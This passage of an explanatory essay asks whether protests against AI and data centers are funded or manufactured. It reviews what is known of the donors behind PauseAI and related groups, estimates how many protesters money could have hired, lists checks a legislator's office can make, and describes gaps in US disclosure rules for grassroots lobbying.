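PauseAI US is a separate organization that PauseAI has publicly disowned (*PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*). Grantable's *Pauseai Us*, a profile based on tax filings, lists one grant, $100,000 from Manifold for Charity in 2024. The group had also received grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes much of Tallinn's giving, but it received nothing in the fund's main round in late 2024.

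PauseAI's British branch accepts money from donors it doesn't name publicly. It asks anyone giving more than £10,000 where the money came from and whether they have major financial interests in AI, and its board must approve the gift. Some donors have good reasons for wanting privacy, such as a job at an AI company. But a legislator who doesn't know the donors has to trust the board, which consists of longstanding PauseAI members.

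Little is publicly known about who funds Irreplaceable or Stop the AI Race. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists 18 partner organizations, including Stop the AI Race, a nurses' union and the climate group Sunrise Movement, but no donors. Two dozen people came to OpenAI's office on the day of the walkout, not many more than the number of partner organizations.

### Were the protests manufactured?

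Several people have claimed that opposition to AI is manufactured or directed by outside groups. Eastman called the September protests manufactured, and her headline mentioned the T-shirts and marching robots. In *There's a Hidden Left-Wing Network Powering the 'Conservative' Rebellion Against Data Centers*, Curtis (2026) attributed conservative opposition to a left-wing network. The US interior secretary, Doug Burgum, blamed "foreign-sourced dark money" for opposition to data centers, and some investors suspected China was behind it. NPR's *The theory taking the rich by storm* found that the theory about China was spreading despite a lack of evidence.

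No evidence has emerged that anyone paid people to march about AI. In the New Orleans case, by contrast, reporters identified the contractor, the price and actors who admitted taking the money. There is evidence that some organizers of AI protests draw salaries and that groups spend money on travel and materials. Matching T-shirts at a protest are not evidence that the marchers were paid.

Hiring a crowd would have been cheap, so protesters' poverty is not a good defense against the charge that the crowd was hired. At the New Orleans rate of $60 each, the two dozen people outside the Dreamforce conference would have cost $1,440. But the low price also makes it hard to believe that a rich sponsor was staging the protests. At the same rate, Anthropic's gifts to Public First Action could have hired more than 600,000 people for an afternoon, and a sponsor with even a small part of that money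 would presumably have hired more than two dozen.

Hired protesters also can't explain how people voted. Stan reports that voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures on the night of the midterms. Earlier in the year, 86 percent of voters in Monterey Park, California, supported a permanent ban on data centers, according to The Tech Oversight Project. A funded campaign may have persuaded some of these voters, but their ballots were secret, so nobody could have checked whether a paid voter had voted as agreed.

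Sacks has blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's negative view of AI. But the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketers who now work on AI safety, found that the public ranked existential risk lowest among possible concerns about AI, below job losses and harm to relationships. If safety donors had created the public's negative view, people would probably worry most about what those donors worry about.

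A better criticism of the protests is that their size may depend on recruiting as well as on public concern. PauseAI's leaders say that people usually join through someone they trust. They cite Doug McAdam's study of Freedom Summer, a dangerous campaign for Black voting rights in Mississippi in 1964. All the applicants believed in the cause. Those who went differed from those who withdrew mainly in having friends in the campaign and organizing experience, not in how strongly they believed. If AI marches work the same way, donors who pay for more organizers will get larger crowds even if nobody's concern grows. The marchers will be sincere and unpaid, but a legislator who ignores the organizing will overestimate how much public concern has risen.

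### Checks that an office could make

A legislator's office can find out most of what it needs to know about a crowd by asking, and it could start with where people live. Organizers who want to influence a particular legislator can collect postcodes from marchers who agree to share them, and her staff can call a few of those marchers, as they would call people who send letters.

Asking about an event's funding is useful even if the organizer won't name every donor, because the total cost limits how many people could have been paid to attend. Suppose a march of 1,000 people cost $6,000. If hired marchers got $60 each, that money could have paid at most 100 of them, so at least 900 people came without pay. This limit holds only if the accounts include all the spending, so a policymaker's office should ask whether partner groups, employers or contractors also spent money.

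Staff can also ask some marchers how they traveled, what they would otherwise have been doing and whether anyone paid them or covered their expenses. People hired to deceive the office may lie, as the actors' contract in New Orleans required, but coaching 30 marchers chosen at random is harder than coaching one spokesperson.

Repeat attendance is worth recording but harder to interpret. Suppose 400 people come to each of two marches. The legislator has seen 450 different people if 350 of them came to both, but 750 if only 50 did. Returning marchers have shown that their concern lasts, but many may be activists who would attend anything. New marchers are better evidence that concern is spreading. The Hong Kong incentive experiment also showed that people who return without pay may have been paid to attend before.

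An office can learn very little from an anonymous online account. Before attributing a threatening post to a protest group, staff should ask whether the group recognizes the author and look at who is sharing the post.

### Disclosure rules and their gaps

An office has to do much of this work itself because American disclosure rules cover election spending and direct lobbying better than campaigns to mobilize the public. Federal lobbying law requires reports on paid lobbyists who contact officials, but not on what a sponsor spends to get citizens to contact them. Some states go further. Washington State, for example, requires sponsors of grassroots lobbying campaigns to register and report their spending.

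Donor disclosure rules depend more on a group's legal form than on what it does. The public can find out who Leading the Future's donors are if it pays for an ad about a candidate, but generally can't find out who Build American AI's donors are if it pays an influencer to talk about China, because Build American AI is a nonprofit and the video isn't about a candidate. Public First Action's donors have the same protection. Tax filings can reveal grants between nonprofits, as they did for PauseAI US, but often only long after a legislator has voted.

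Campaign Legal Center wants stronger transparency rules to make political money easier to trace. But a legislator judging a crowd or a pile of letters would learn less from donors' names than from a prompt report of how much the sponsor spent, how many people it contacted, and whether it paid any of those who responded. Sponsors could report all of that without naming donors, such as an engineer who gives to PauseAI and doesn't want her employer to know.
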